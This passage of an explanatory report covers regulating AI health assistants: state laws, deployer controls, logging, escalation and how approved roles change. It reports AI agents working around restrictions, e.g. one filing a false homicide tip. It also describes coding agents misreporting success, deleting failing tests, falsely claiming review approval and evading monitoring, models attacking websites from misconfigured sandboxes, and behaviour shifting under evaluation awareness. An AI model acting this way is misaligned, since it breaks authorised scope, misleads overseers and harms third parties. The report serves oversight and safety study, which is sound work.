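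Winning a lawsuit is also of little use if the company can't pay. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company faced several suits from families whose teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves. The winning bids for its assets come to just over $52 million, and families who win damages may have to compete with other creditors. Garfield's clients are better protected because the firm has insurance to pay claims against it. States could require companies that offer health advice to carry such insurance.

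### Federal challenges to state laws

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that obstruct federal priorities. Its first action concerned Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, not a therapy ban. The department joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed against the state in April 2026, and a federal court paused enforcement. Colorado replaced the law with a much narrower one in May. By late July the Justice Department had taken no other action under the order, and the Commerce Department hadn't published its evaluation of burdensome state laws, which was due in March.

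An executive order can't repeal a state law, so opponents of these laws need a court ruling or an act of Congress. In June two members of the House released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. It would not block state laws on the use of AI or laws that apply to everyone, so Pennsylvania's medical practice act would probably survive, as would limits on how Illinois therapists use AI. Nevada's ban may be more vulnerable, because a company could argue that a rule about what a system is programmed to do regulates its development.

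## How developers and deployers keep a system within its role

A legislature can forbid a chatbot from giving medical advice, but the companies that build and run it have to make it comply. The developer trains norms into the model. The deployer writes instructions, limits the tools and data the system can reach, and keeps logs so that a person can see what it did and take over when necessary.

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant answers questions about bills. A patient signs in, writes that the hospital charged her twice for a visit in April, and asks for a refund. She adds that her lisinopril makes her cough and asks whether she can stop taking it. The assistant should check the payments and refund the duplicate. It should leave the question about lisinopril to a clinician, who can check her blood pressure and choose a replacement.

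### Norms trained into the model

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution it published in January 2026. The constitution's examples of good professional conduct include staying within the scope of "what you've been asked and authorized to do". OpenAI's *Model Spec* similarly says that its models should act within an "agreed-upon scope of autonomy". It also ranks the instructions of the deployer (which it calls the "developer") above the user's, so the patient shouldn't be able to turn the billing assistant into a medical adviser just by asking.

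OpenAI's usage policies, by contrast, bind its customers. They forbid "tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Telling the patient that lisinopril often causes a dry cough is general information, but telling her to stop taking it is tailored advice. Because the rule depends on licensing law, what it forbids may differ from one state to the next. OpenAI can close the account of a customer who breaks the rule, but only if it detects the violation.

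Trained norms apply in every product built on the model, and they can cover requests that nobody foresaw. If the hospital's instructions never mention drugs, the assistant may still send the question about lisinopril to a clinician. But the model can't learn from training who at this hospital may approve a $400 refund. The norm of staying within bounds also competes with the model's tendency to finish what it has started. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's name for one result, "persistence", in which Claude, unable to complete a task as given, "works around a restriction instead of stopping". A billing assistant with this fault and a $100 limit on refunds might split a $400 refund into four.

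### The deployer's instructions

The hospital can write instructions that cover what training can't, such as the refund limit, the topics the assistant may discuss and the department that handles everything else. These instructions should be enough for most ordinary requests, provided the model follows them.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested whether models stay within an assigned role. They gave 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) narrow jobs, then sent them requests both inside and outside those jobs. The score combined how often a model accepted requests within its job and how often it declined the rest. The best model scored about 80 per cent, and one of the Llama 3 models scored about 24 per cent. Adding a short reminder of the job to the prompt raised the scores substantially. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the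 figures are a poor guide to current products. The method is still useful because it penalises a model that stays in its role by refusing nearly everything.

A deployer may notice too much refusal sooner than too little. If the billing assistant receives 10,000 messages a month, 300 of them off topic, and declines 80 per cent of those 300, it will answer 60 messages it should have declined. If it also wrongly declines 2 per cent of the billing questions, it will turn away 194 people. Many of the 194 will complain, while the 60 who got an answer may be pleased with it. A hospital that responds to complaints by adjusting the assistant's instructions will therefore tend to loosen them.

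Instructions also fail if the limit is in a file that the agent never opens. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 163 skills for research agents, each with an instruction file that the agent opens when a task seems to need it. The researchers searched all the files for wording that limited a skill's scope, checked each match by hand, and confirmed an explicit limit in 10.

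That count overstates the problem, because a skill for drawing graphs has little need for a warning about diagnosis. The figures are more worrying for clinical, regulatory and translational research, where 5 of the 9 skills had a confirmed limit, and for medical imaging, neuroscience and pathology, where 2 of the 6 did. The search may have missed limits in unusual wording, so more skills could have them. Most of the researchers work for the company that maintains the library, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

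The library's README, an introduction written mainly for people, contains some of the missing limits. For example, it describes the imaging and pathology skills as research-only. But an agent doesn't load the README when it uses a skill, and a person who installs one skill by name may never read it. The clinical reporting skill is better because its own instructions label the output a draft not for clinical use and direct the agent to stop if nobody qualified has reviewed it. But Kassis and colleagues warn that an agent may skip a stop condition, and they didn't test how often that happens.

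### Permissions on tools and data

Under the principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security, an account gets only the access its task requires. The billing assistant needs to read the invoices and payments of the patient who has signed in. It doesn't need her medical chart, anyone else's invoices, or the system that sends orders to the pharmacy. With these limits, even if a patient persuaded the assistant to cancel her lisinopril, her prescription would not change.

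The software that carries out the agent's requests has to enforce these limits. In the skills library, 100 of the 163 skills list their expected tools, but the lists are advisory and only some host programs act on them. Of those 100 skills, 94 list a shell, which is a tool for running commands on a computer. A shell can do so many things that permission to use one does little to define the agent's role unless something else restricts the commands.

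Permissions have to cover totals as well as single actions. A limit of $100 per refund doesn't stop an assistant from making the same mistake for 5,000 patients and paying out half a million dollars overnight. The hospital could add a daily limit and require staff approval for anything above it.

Permissions don't limit what the assistant writes. It can tell the patient that she can stop her tablets without any special access, so the hospital has to rely on the model's training, the instructions it gives the model and perhaps a second program that checks each reply. The version of Google's AMIE that was supposed to withhold individual advice had such a checker, and it still gave advice in one conversation in ten.

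### The incidents of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds: running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

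In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had the job of inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune, the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

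A hospital could make the same mistake with permissions, although this case involved no patient or clinician. An agent with live web access can both read pages and submit forms unless its software separates the two, because both require only a browser. Almost anyone asked to practise on random websites would know not to send the police a false tip. The model's training evidently hadn't taught it this reliably, and a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control kept the tip from detectives.

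Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. That was 81 days after the model had sent the tip. The company said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting off access is blunter than changing the training, but it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. However, tests without the live web are less like the work that customers will give the model.

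### Logging and escalation

A log records what users asked, what the system replied and which tools it used. It prevents nothing unless someone reads it and acts on it. For a refund, reading it the next day may be soon enough, because the hospital can correct the account. But if the assistant told the patient to stop taking her tablets, she may already have stopped by then.

Large deployments produce far more logs than people can read. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that found four cases in which models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. At a minute per transcript, one person working full time would need about 4,000 years to read all 481 million. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, and it will mainly find the kinds of failure that somebody thought to look for.

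The log also has to record actions directly, because an agent's own account of its work may be wrong. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in a similar share. Some added code to a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. One agent that was assigned to convert a set of tests deleted a failing test and reported that it had converted them. A billing department that read only the assistant's daily summary could miss errors like these.

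A faster check can stop an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) that detects when models try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

The alerts are useful only if people keep paying attention to them. Suppose the billing assistant takes 200,000 actions a month and 20 of them fall outside its role. A classifier that catches 19 of the 20 but also flags 0.5% of the legitimate actions would produce about 1,019 alerts, of which fewer than 2 in 100 would be genuine. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss every alert. The hospital could send alerts only for flagged actions that are hard to undo and let the classifier block the rest without one.

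Escalation usually depends on the assistant recognising that a case is outside its role. The question about lisinopril is easy to recognise because it names a drug. If the patient instead wrote that she had "finally got rid of the cough", the assistant would have little reason to suspect that she had stopped her tablets. Somebody also has to receive the cases the assistant passes on. If it works all night but the nurse's inbox opens at nine, then for half the day nobody is available to take them.

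### When one mistake defeats several layers

Layers can fail together, so three layers that each catch 90 per cent of errors may let through more than the one error in 1,000 expected if they worked independently. In the cybersecurity tests that The Next Web describes, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment and connected it to the open internet. The models were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards of released products, as is normal in such tests.

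The misconfiguration removed the barrier around the models and made their instructions false, so a model that would never knowingly attack a real company had good reason to think that no real company was there. One model attacked a company's website in four separate runs, and another uploaded a malicious software package. Anthropic has since said that it relied on one layer of defence when it needed several.

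The hospital could create the same problem by testing its billing assistant on "practice" accounts that somebody had accidentally linked to real patients. The test environment should therefore have no access to real accounts, even if the instructions tell the assistant that it is only practicing.

How much protection a system needs depends on what it is allowed to do, as *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* argues. An assistant that only explains bills doesn't need a nurse on call to approve its replies, but one that can send accounts to a debt collector needs more than a daily log. The argument rests on 18 interviews and nobody has tested it yet, though it seems clearly right about sending accounts to a debt collector.

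### What tests of staying in role can show

Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that a program isn't supposed to leave (unrelated to Utah's regulatory sandbox). The developer deliberately weakens the sandbox and counts how often each version uses passwords or files from outside it. The old version does so in 40 of 100 scenarios and the new one in 3.

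The weakened sandbox gives the model opportunities that a well-run system wouldn't, so 3 per cent isn't the rate to expect in ordinary work. The comparison is more informative than either number, but it applies only to these scenarios. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

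Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. Under Claude's constitution, the model should behave the same way "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's audits of a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, signs inside the model linked its sense of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 36 per cent for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The criticism is fair, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not do so when deployed in a billing department.

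*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared tests with real use in long tasks where an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or another obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and correct and incorrect descriptions pushed the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

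If the same holds for other models, a sandbox test may make them look worse than they are, but a developer can't assume so without checking. A hospital would learn more by testing its own assistant, with its own instructions and permissions, on messages like those its patients send. After launch, the hospital could compare a random sample of real conversations with the test results.

### Why the role should set the standard

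These controls keep a system within its role, which helps people only if the role is a good one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should meet the normative standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. It argues against the common alternative of training a system to do whatever its user prefers.

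Part of their case is that preferences are a poor record of what people value. The patient wants to hear that she can stop her tablets, but she also values her health, and a system that learns from her satisfaction with each reply will learn only about the first. People's values may also conflict in ways that no single scale can capture. A theory on which an agent should satisfy preferences as fully as possible also leaves open which preferences deserve to be satisfied. If the hospital charged the patient only once and she still wants a refund, her preference is clear, but the assistant should refuse.

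Others have a stake too, since the hospital wants the bill paid and other patients want their records kept private. To add up everyone's preferences, someone would have to decide how much each person's count. Relying on a role is more practical, because people who disagree about a great deal can still agree on what a billing clerk should do. Health professions already work this way. For example, a pharmacist who hands over whatever customers ask for is doing the job badly, even if the customers are pleased.

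Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, add that professional standards are more detailed than general principles such as fairness or avoiding harm. A doctor may ask intrusive questions that would be rude from a stranger, and a lawyer may take a client's side. One language model may act as translator, lawyer and medical adviser on the same day, so it needs a way to determine which standards apply. Professionals also dispute and revise their standards, so a model can't simply look up the right ones.

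The main objection is that whoever defines a role can define it unjustly or too narrowly. Many American hospitals reduce or cancel the bills of low-income patients who apply for help. A hospital could instruct its AI billing assistant to discuss payment plans and never mention this help. The assistant would stay within its role while patients paid bills they could have had reduced or cancelled. Health professions have also had roles that were too narrow, as when registered nurses needed a physician's order to take a patient's blood pressure.

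In principle, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' answer is that patients should help negotiate the standards. In practice, a manager may write the assistant's instructions in an afternoon without asking any patients. Some limits must therefore come from outside the hospital, through the law or norms that the developer doesn't let deployers switch off. The same reasoning applies to professional ethics. Asscher and Musolesi report a prevalent view, in several professions, that a professional ethic must give way to more general ethics when the two conflict. They don't take a side, and they cite others who see no separation between the two.

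### A billing assistant hears about an overdose

A woman disputing an $18 pharmacy charge on her father's account asks when the hospital will refund it. She says the pharmacy gave him the wrong pill organiser, he took a whole week's tablets by mistake this morning, and he is now hard to wake.

She has asked only about money, so an assistant that sticks to its topic would explain the refund. One with stricter instructions might add that it can't discuss medicines. Both replies follow the written role, but her father could die as a result of either. Tool permissions make no difference, because the assistant needs no special access to tell her to call an ambulance. Someone reviewing the logs may not find the conversation until the next morning.

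A human billing clerk would tell her to hang up and call the emergency number. Nobody would call that practising medicine or accept "I only do billing" as an excuse for saying nothing. The clerk's role includes a minimum duty to warn her because the clerk heard about the emergency. The assistant has heard the same thing and can give the same warning, so its role should include that duty too. Under Claude's constitution, Claude should direct users to emergency services or basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, and this is one of the few things a deployer can't switch off.

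The hospital should still write the duty into the role, so that it can add what the developer doesn't know and test the result. It might read like this:

- If a message suggests that anyone may be in immediate danger, stop the billing task and say so first.
- Tell the user to call the emergency number now, and give the number for the local poison centre if a drug or chemical may be involved.
- Alert the nurse on duty and pass on the whole conversation.
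- Do not judge whether the dose is dangerous, suggest a treatment or advise waiting to see what happens.

The last item keeps the duty from growing into a medical role. The assistant doesn't know which tablets the father took, how much he weighs or how well his kidneys work. It would need those facts to say whether he is safe, but it can say without them that somebody should look at him now. Ontario's rules similarly exempt first aid from the limits on who may treat people, without opening the rest of medicine to everyone.

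The assistant may often raise false alarms, since people also write that a bill "nearly killed" them. Suppose 100,000 people use it each year and 20 of them mention a real emergency. It recognises 18 of these and mistakenly warns 500 other people, who each read a few unnecessary sentences. If the nurse spends five minutes on each of the 518 alerts, the hospital pays for about 43 hours of work a year, which is very little for 18 chances to save a life.

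The balance of benefit and harm would change if the assistant called the ambulance or the police itself. Five hundred mistaken calls could send strangers to people's doors and delay help for someone else, and the false tip in Philadelphia shows that a model can contact the authorities without good reason. So the assistant's duty should be to tell the user and alert the hospital's staff, who can call the woman back and send an ambulance if she doesn't answer.

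The hospital needs to include this conversation in its tests. A test that counts every off-topic reply as a failure would penalize the warning, and a developer who tuned the assistant to that test would train it to talk about the $18 instead of giving the warning.

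## Moving the boundary as capabilities change

A hospital that defines its billing assistant's role well this year may have to revise it next year because the model has changed, different patients are using the assistant, or something has gone wrong. The same problem arises more slowly in the health professions, which have usually moved their boundaries by lobbying for a new law with whatever evidence was available. California has a way to gather evidence before the law is changed.

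### California's pilot projects

Since 1972 California has had a programme, now called Health Workforce Pilot Projects, that can waive the laws against learning and performing tasks outside one's scope of practice. The California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis* (2013) lists what an applicant must supply, including the tasks to be taught, the patients the trainees will treat, baseline data and a plan for keeping patients safe. The sponsor must be a community hospital or clinic, a non-profit educational institution or a government agency, so a company couldn't apply on its own.

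California sends each application to the licensing boards and professional associations, and holds a public meeting before it decides. It also lets the public examine the raw data behind each project's results. In Utah, by contrast, the medical board learned of Doctronic's waiver after the service was live.

The *Health Workforce Pilot Projects Program Overview* from HCAI, the California department that runs the programme, reports 175 applications and 121 approvals, with 77 projects leading to a change in the law. That share is impressive, but dozens of the early applications concerned nurse practitioners, so several projects may have contributed to the same law. The programme's statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code*, says that licensing laws should incorporate innovations likely to improve care. It also mentions the careers of the people who train in a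 pilot. England overlooked trainees' careers when it expanded the physician associate role.

### The abortion-care project

In 2005 California let nurse practitioners, nurse-midwives and physician assistants end an early pregnancy with drugs, but only physicians could perform a "surgical" abortion. The legislature's lawyers thought "surgical" included aspiration, in which a clinician empties the uterus with gentle suction. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) applied for a waiver to test whether the other three professions could perform aspiration safely.

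*Safety of aspiration abortion performed by nurse practitioners, certified nurse midwives* (Weitz, Taylor and colleagues, 2013) covers 11,487 procedures. Forty newly trained clinicians performed 5,675 of them, and nearly 100 physicians, who had an average of 14 years' experience with abortions (UCSF, 2013), performed the other 5,812. The comparison wasn't randomised.

Complications occurred within four weeks of 1.8 per cent of the newly trained clinicians' procedures and 0.9 per cent of the physicians'. Most were minor, such as an incomplete abortion or a mild infection. *Abortion procedures by APRNs and Pas* (2014), a summary in a journal for physician assistants, reports that the researchers had decided beforehand to accept a difference of up to 2 percentage points. The published rates imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.3 extra complications per 100 procedures.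 The whole interval is below 2, so the newly trained clinicians met the researchers' standard for non-inferiority.

The interval also lies entirely above zero, so the difference was statistically significant. UCSF's announcement nevertheless said that the two groups' rates were statistically no different, and *Safety and acceptability of NPs, CNMs, and PAs as abortion providers*, a later brief from the university's research group ANSIRH, reported "no significant differences". The study supports the more limited claim that any extra risk was smaller than the margin. That margin was generous, since adding 2 points to the physicians' rate would have more than tripled it. The researchers did expect the trainees' rate to fall with experience.

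A bill to let the project's trainees continue the work failed in a Senate committee in 2012. A broader bill, AB 154, passed the next year by 50 votes to 25 in the Assembly and 25 to 11 in the Senate (California State Assembly, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments*, 2013). The governor signed it (Los Angeles Times, *Brown signs bill to let nurse-practitioners, others perform abortions*). The California Catholic Conference had objected to abortion and to these clinicians' shorter training, and evidence from the study could address only the second objection. AB 154 required training and used the pilot's protocols as the standard until 2016, so the clinicians it authorized were prepared in much the same way as those in the study.

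The whole process took eight years and four months. The application and approval dates come from HCAI's *Health Workforce Pilot Projects Program Index of Applications*, and the dates of the procedures from UCSF:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Application to approval, August 2005 to March 2007 | 19 months |
| Approval to first procedures, August 2007 | 4 months |
| Procedures in the published study, to August 2011 | 4 years |
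| Last of these procedures to publication, January 2013 | 17 months |
| Publication to law in force, January 2014 | 12 months |

Less than half of that time was spent collecting data. Meanwhile, the American Civil Liberties Union of California, which supported the bill, told legislators that 52 per cent of the state's counties had no abortion provider outside hospitals. Some rural women travelled up to five hours. Delay also pushes some abortions into the second trimester, when they are riskier and cost more.

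The pilot eased this problem a little, because its clinicians could keep treating patients while the argument went on. The state extended the waiver eight times, once for only six weeks, and the legislature then added a final year, so no clinician had to stop between the end of the study and the start of the law.

An AI service could reach 5,675 patients in days, so the four years of procedures could be shortened enormously, but follow-up would still take four weeks because complications take that long to appear. A bigger difficulty is that an AI company would probably have replaced its model several times during the eight years, whereas aspiration remained much the same procedure and the results still applied when the law passed.

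### Approving changes in advance

For medical devices, the FDA addresses this difficulty by letting a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application, then make the planned changes without applying again. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that such plans may be especially useful for AI that its makers expect to change over time. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their likely effects.

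Suppose a company sells software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and wants it to work with a cheaper camera next year. In its plan, the company could commit to retraining the software on the new camera's pictures and testing it on 5,000 more it had set aside. The new version would have to catch at least as much disease as the old one and clear at least as many healthy eyes. The company would also consider in the plan whether blurred pictures might cause more missed cases. If the new version failed the test, clinics would keep using the old one.

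A plan like this works because the company knows what it will change and how to measure the result. It can't cover a new intended use, so it wouldn't let the company start diagnosing glaucoma. It is also a poor fit for an agent built on somebody else's language model, because the company can't describe that model's next version in advance. James Hennessy, a lawyer quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), warned that an agent approved in January might work quite differently by July. He thought none of the FDA's recent adaptations was really designed for technology that evolves on its own.

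When a supplier replaces the model, it is safest to test the new one in the same role before any patient uses it. The annual retest in some licensing proposals could come months too late. Total scores aren't enough to judge the new version. Suppose the old version handled 9,700 of 10,000 past cases correctly and the new one handles 9,800. The new version might have fixed 160 mistakes and introduced 60 others. If many of those 60 cases involve patients who take anticoagulants, the hospital should keep using the old version for patients on those drugs, even though its total score is lower.

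A new model can also differ greatly from its predecessor in how well it stays within its role. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while its successor never did. That is a large improvement on one company's test, but a deployer that had built its controls around the older model's behaviour would still need to check them again, and the next model might be worse at staying within its role.

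### What should trigger a review

A calendar is a bad guide to when a role needs review, because the events that matter don't keep to one. For software that renews prescriptions, the triggers might look like this:

| Trigger | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier replaces the language model | Which past cases it now gets wrong, and whether it still hands over the right patients |
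| New users | The service opens to Spanish speakers | Results for the new group, with a clinician approving the early cases |
| New tools or settings | The software can now message patients between renewals | What it could do by mistake, and who would see it |
| An incident | A patient with failing kidneys gets a renewal she shouldn't have | How many other patients had the same problem, and whether to narrow the role meanwhile |
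| Better evidence | Someone links renewals to later hospital stays | Whether the role should become wider or narrower |

New users can arrive without anyone deciding to admit them. An interviewee told Managed Healthcare Executive that emergency patients after COVID-19 differed from those before it. A service could therefore set a measurable trigger for review, such as a doubling in the share of patients over 75, so that the review doesn't depend on someone noticing the change.

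An incident at one hospital should prompt a review at every hospital that uses the same version of the system, since every copy has the same fault. Regulators are most likely to neglect better evidence as a trigger for review, because no injured patient is complaining. If they do neglect it, every review will start with a change or a mistake, and a role that has proved too narrow may stay that way for years.

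### Expiry dates and automatic narrowing

A permission with an expiry date ends unless someone makes the case for renewing it. California's pilots ran for about a year at a time, as Utah's agreements do. For an AI system, the permission could end on a set date or when the model changes, whichever comes first. The regulator has to finish its review before then, or patients may lose the service at short notice.

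Automatic narrowing is a rule, written beforehand, that reduces a system's role after a given amount of harm. Under Utah's general rules for its pilots, a system returns to full physician review after a severe adverse event. Such a rule allows a fast response, because nobody has to win an argument with the company while patients are still at risk, but it is difficult to decide how much harm should trigger it.

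Suppose the renewal software normally makes one serious error a month, and the rule restores full review after three in the same month. At that rate, chance alone will trigger the rule in about 8 per cent of months, and at least once in 63 per cent of years. If the true error rate triples, the rule has a 58 per cent chance of being triggered each month. Raising the threshold to five errors cuts the false alarms to about 4 per cent of years, but also cuts the chance of catching the tripled rate to 18 per cent a month.

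A low threshold is therefore workable only if a false alarm does little damage. Two weeks of physician review might be tolerable once a year, but a complete shutdown would not be, particularly for patients who have no doctor.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the speed of change

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI agents in unfamiliar, game-like environments without telling them the rules or the goal. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported that the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3 per cent, an ARC Prize figure quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

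That took eight months, less than half the time California needed to approve the abortion-care pilot. An agency that reviews systems once a year could base its decision on a model nobody uses anymore, which can make a rule too strict as well as too loose. If a regulator barred a task because early 2026 models failed at it, that failure is no longer good evidence about December's models.

A model's performance also depends on the software around it. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with an adapter that also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations, and that GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100 per cent with an adapter. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If a clinic changes only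 its settings, the system may therefore behave quite differently from the one it tested, even though the model's name is the same.

A jump like this doesn't by itself justify widening a system's role. ARC Prize says that the environments have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A player can usually learn from a wrong move, but a wrong prescription may do a patient irreversible harm. The score is also an average, while the safety of a prescribing role depends on rare failures.

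Even a perfect score would be relevant only to competence, not to authority or access. But the score can reasonably prompt a review. If a model is suddenly much better at working out unfamiliar situations, that is a good reason to test it on tasks its predecessor failed, using cases from those tasks and the settings the clinic will use.

### When a less accurate service does less harm

Even a good test of the task leaves open whether an AI system should do it, because the alternative isn't always a clinician. Suppose 10,000 people ask for help with a prescription. An AI system would make a serious error in 30 cases, and clinicians would make one in 20. If none of these people got help, 100 would come to serious harm.

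If the AI system serves everyone, 30 people are seriously harmed. If only clinicians may do the work and they can serve everyone, 20 people are. But if clinicians cannot serve a share *u* of people, they harm 20(1 − *u*) people and lack of care harms another 100*u*, for a total of 20 + 80*u*. The two rules result in equal harm when 20 + 80*u* = 30, which gives *u* = 12.5 per cent.

| Share unserved under the clinician-only rule | Harmed under that rule | Harmed if AI serves everyone | Harmed if AI serves only those clinicians can't |
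|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 5% | 24 | 30 | 20.5 |
| 12.5% | 30 | 30 | 21.25 |
| 25% | 40 | 30 | 22.5 |

The last column shows a better option than either rule, in which clinicians see everyone they can and the AI system takes the rest. The total is then 20 + 10*u*, which is lower than under either rule whenever some people can see a clinician and others can't. This is hard to arrange because somebody has to establish who really can't see a clinician, and a cheap service will attract people who could. Clinics may also respond by hiring fewer clinicians, which would increase *u*.

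The break-even share is sensitive to the rate of serious harm among unserved people, which is the hardest figure to measure because people who never got an appointment seldom appear in records. If 0.5 per cent of unserved people come to serious harm instead of 1 per cent, the break-even share rises from 12.5 to 33 per cent. If 2 per cent do, it falls to under 6 per cent.

The error rates are uncertain as well. A trial would need about 39,000 patients in each group to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing an error rate of 0.3 per cent from one of 0.2 per cent. Most decisions about AI roles will have to rely on much less evidence. The calculation also assumes that the AI system helps everyone who asks. If it handed over 10 per cent of them and half of those then found nobody to see, its total would rise from 30 to 33, and the break-even share would rise to about 16 per cent.

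Counting every serious harm equally hides other differences. The people who go unserved are likely to be poorer or to live further from a clinic, so a rule that is safer on average may put most of its risk on them. Someone injured by an AI system can at least try to sue its maker, while someone who deteriorates on a waiting list often has nobody to blame. Regulators hear much more about the injuries AI systems cause than about the harm from waiting, which probably makes them stricter than the totals alone would justify.

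### Narrowing quickly and widening slowly

The usual advice is to narrow a role as soon as something seems wrong and widen it only after careful study. This is sensible when a system could repeat an error across thousands of patients before anyone responds. Widening is also harder to reverse than it looks. England, for example, restricted physician associates after they had already built careers in the role. But waiting also does harm, and how long a regulator should wait depends partly on how quickly it could stop a bad system.

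Suppose the 10,000 requests come in every month, and a quarter of people go unserved. If the AI system works as expected, it would reduce the number of people seriously harmed from 40 a month to 30, so delaying it for another year of study would leave 120 more people seriously harmed. But the system might have a hidden fault that raises its error rate to 1 per cent, and it would then seriously harm 100 people a month, 60 more than under the clinician-only rule.

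If nobody would notice the fault for a year, starting now risks 720 extra harms to prevent 120, so the regulator should wait unless it is at least 86 per cent sure that the system is sound. If monitoring would expose the fault and stop the system within two months, the possible loss falls to 120, the same as the possible gain. The regulator should then start as soon as the system is more likely than not to be sound.

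A regulator has less reason to widen a role slowly if it can narrow the role again quickly. To do that, somebody must link prescriptions to hospital records and count the harm every few weeks, which few pilots have done. The regulator must also be willing to act, and clinicians must be ready to take over at least the most urgent cases. Where these conditions are not met, or where the harm would take years to appear, the older advice to wait is still right.

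Widening a role slowly should mean taking small steps, such as adding one group of drugs at a time, with enough patients at each step to learn something. The gaps between steps needn't be long. In California, legislators used evidence from four years of procedures, but no evidence came from the 19 months before approval. A regulator could set a date for each decision and publish its reasons if it refuses. If it misses the date, the role shouldn't widen automatically, as it would under the Cicero Institute's bill, because an overworked office would then approve the systems it had least time to examine.
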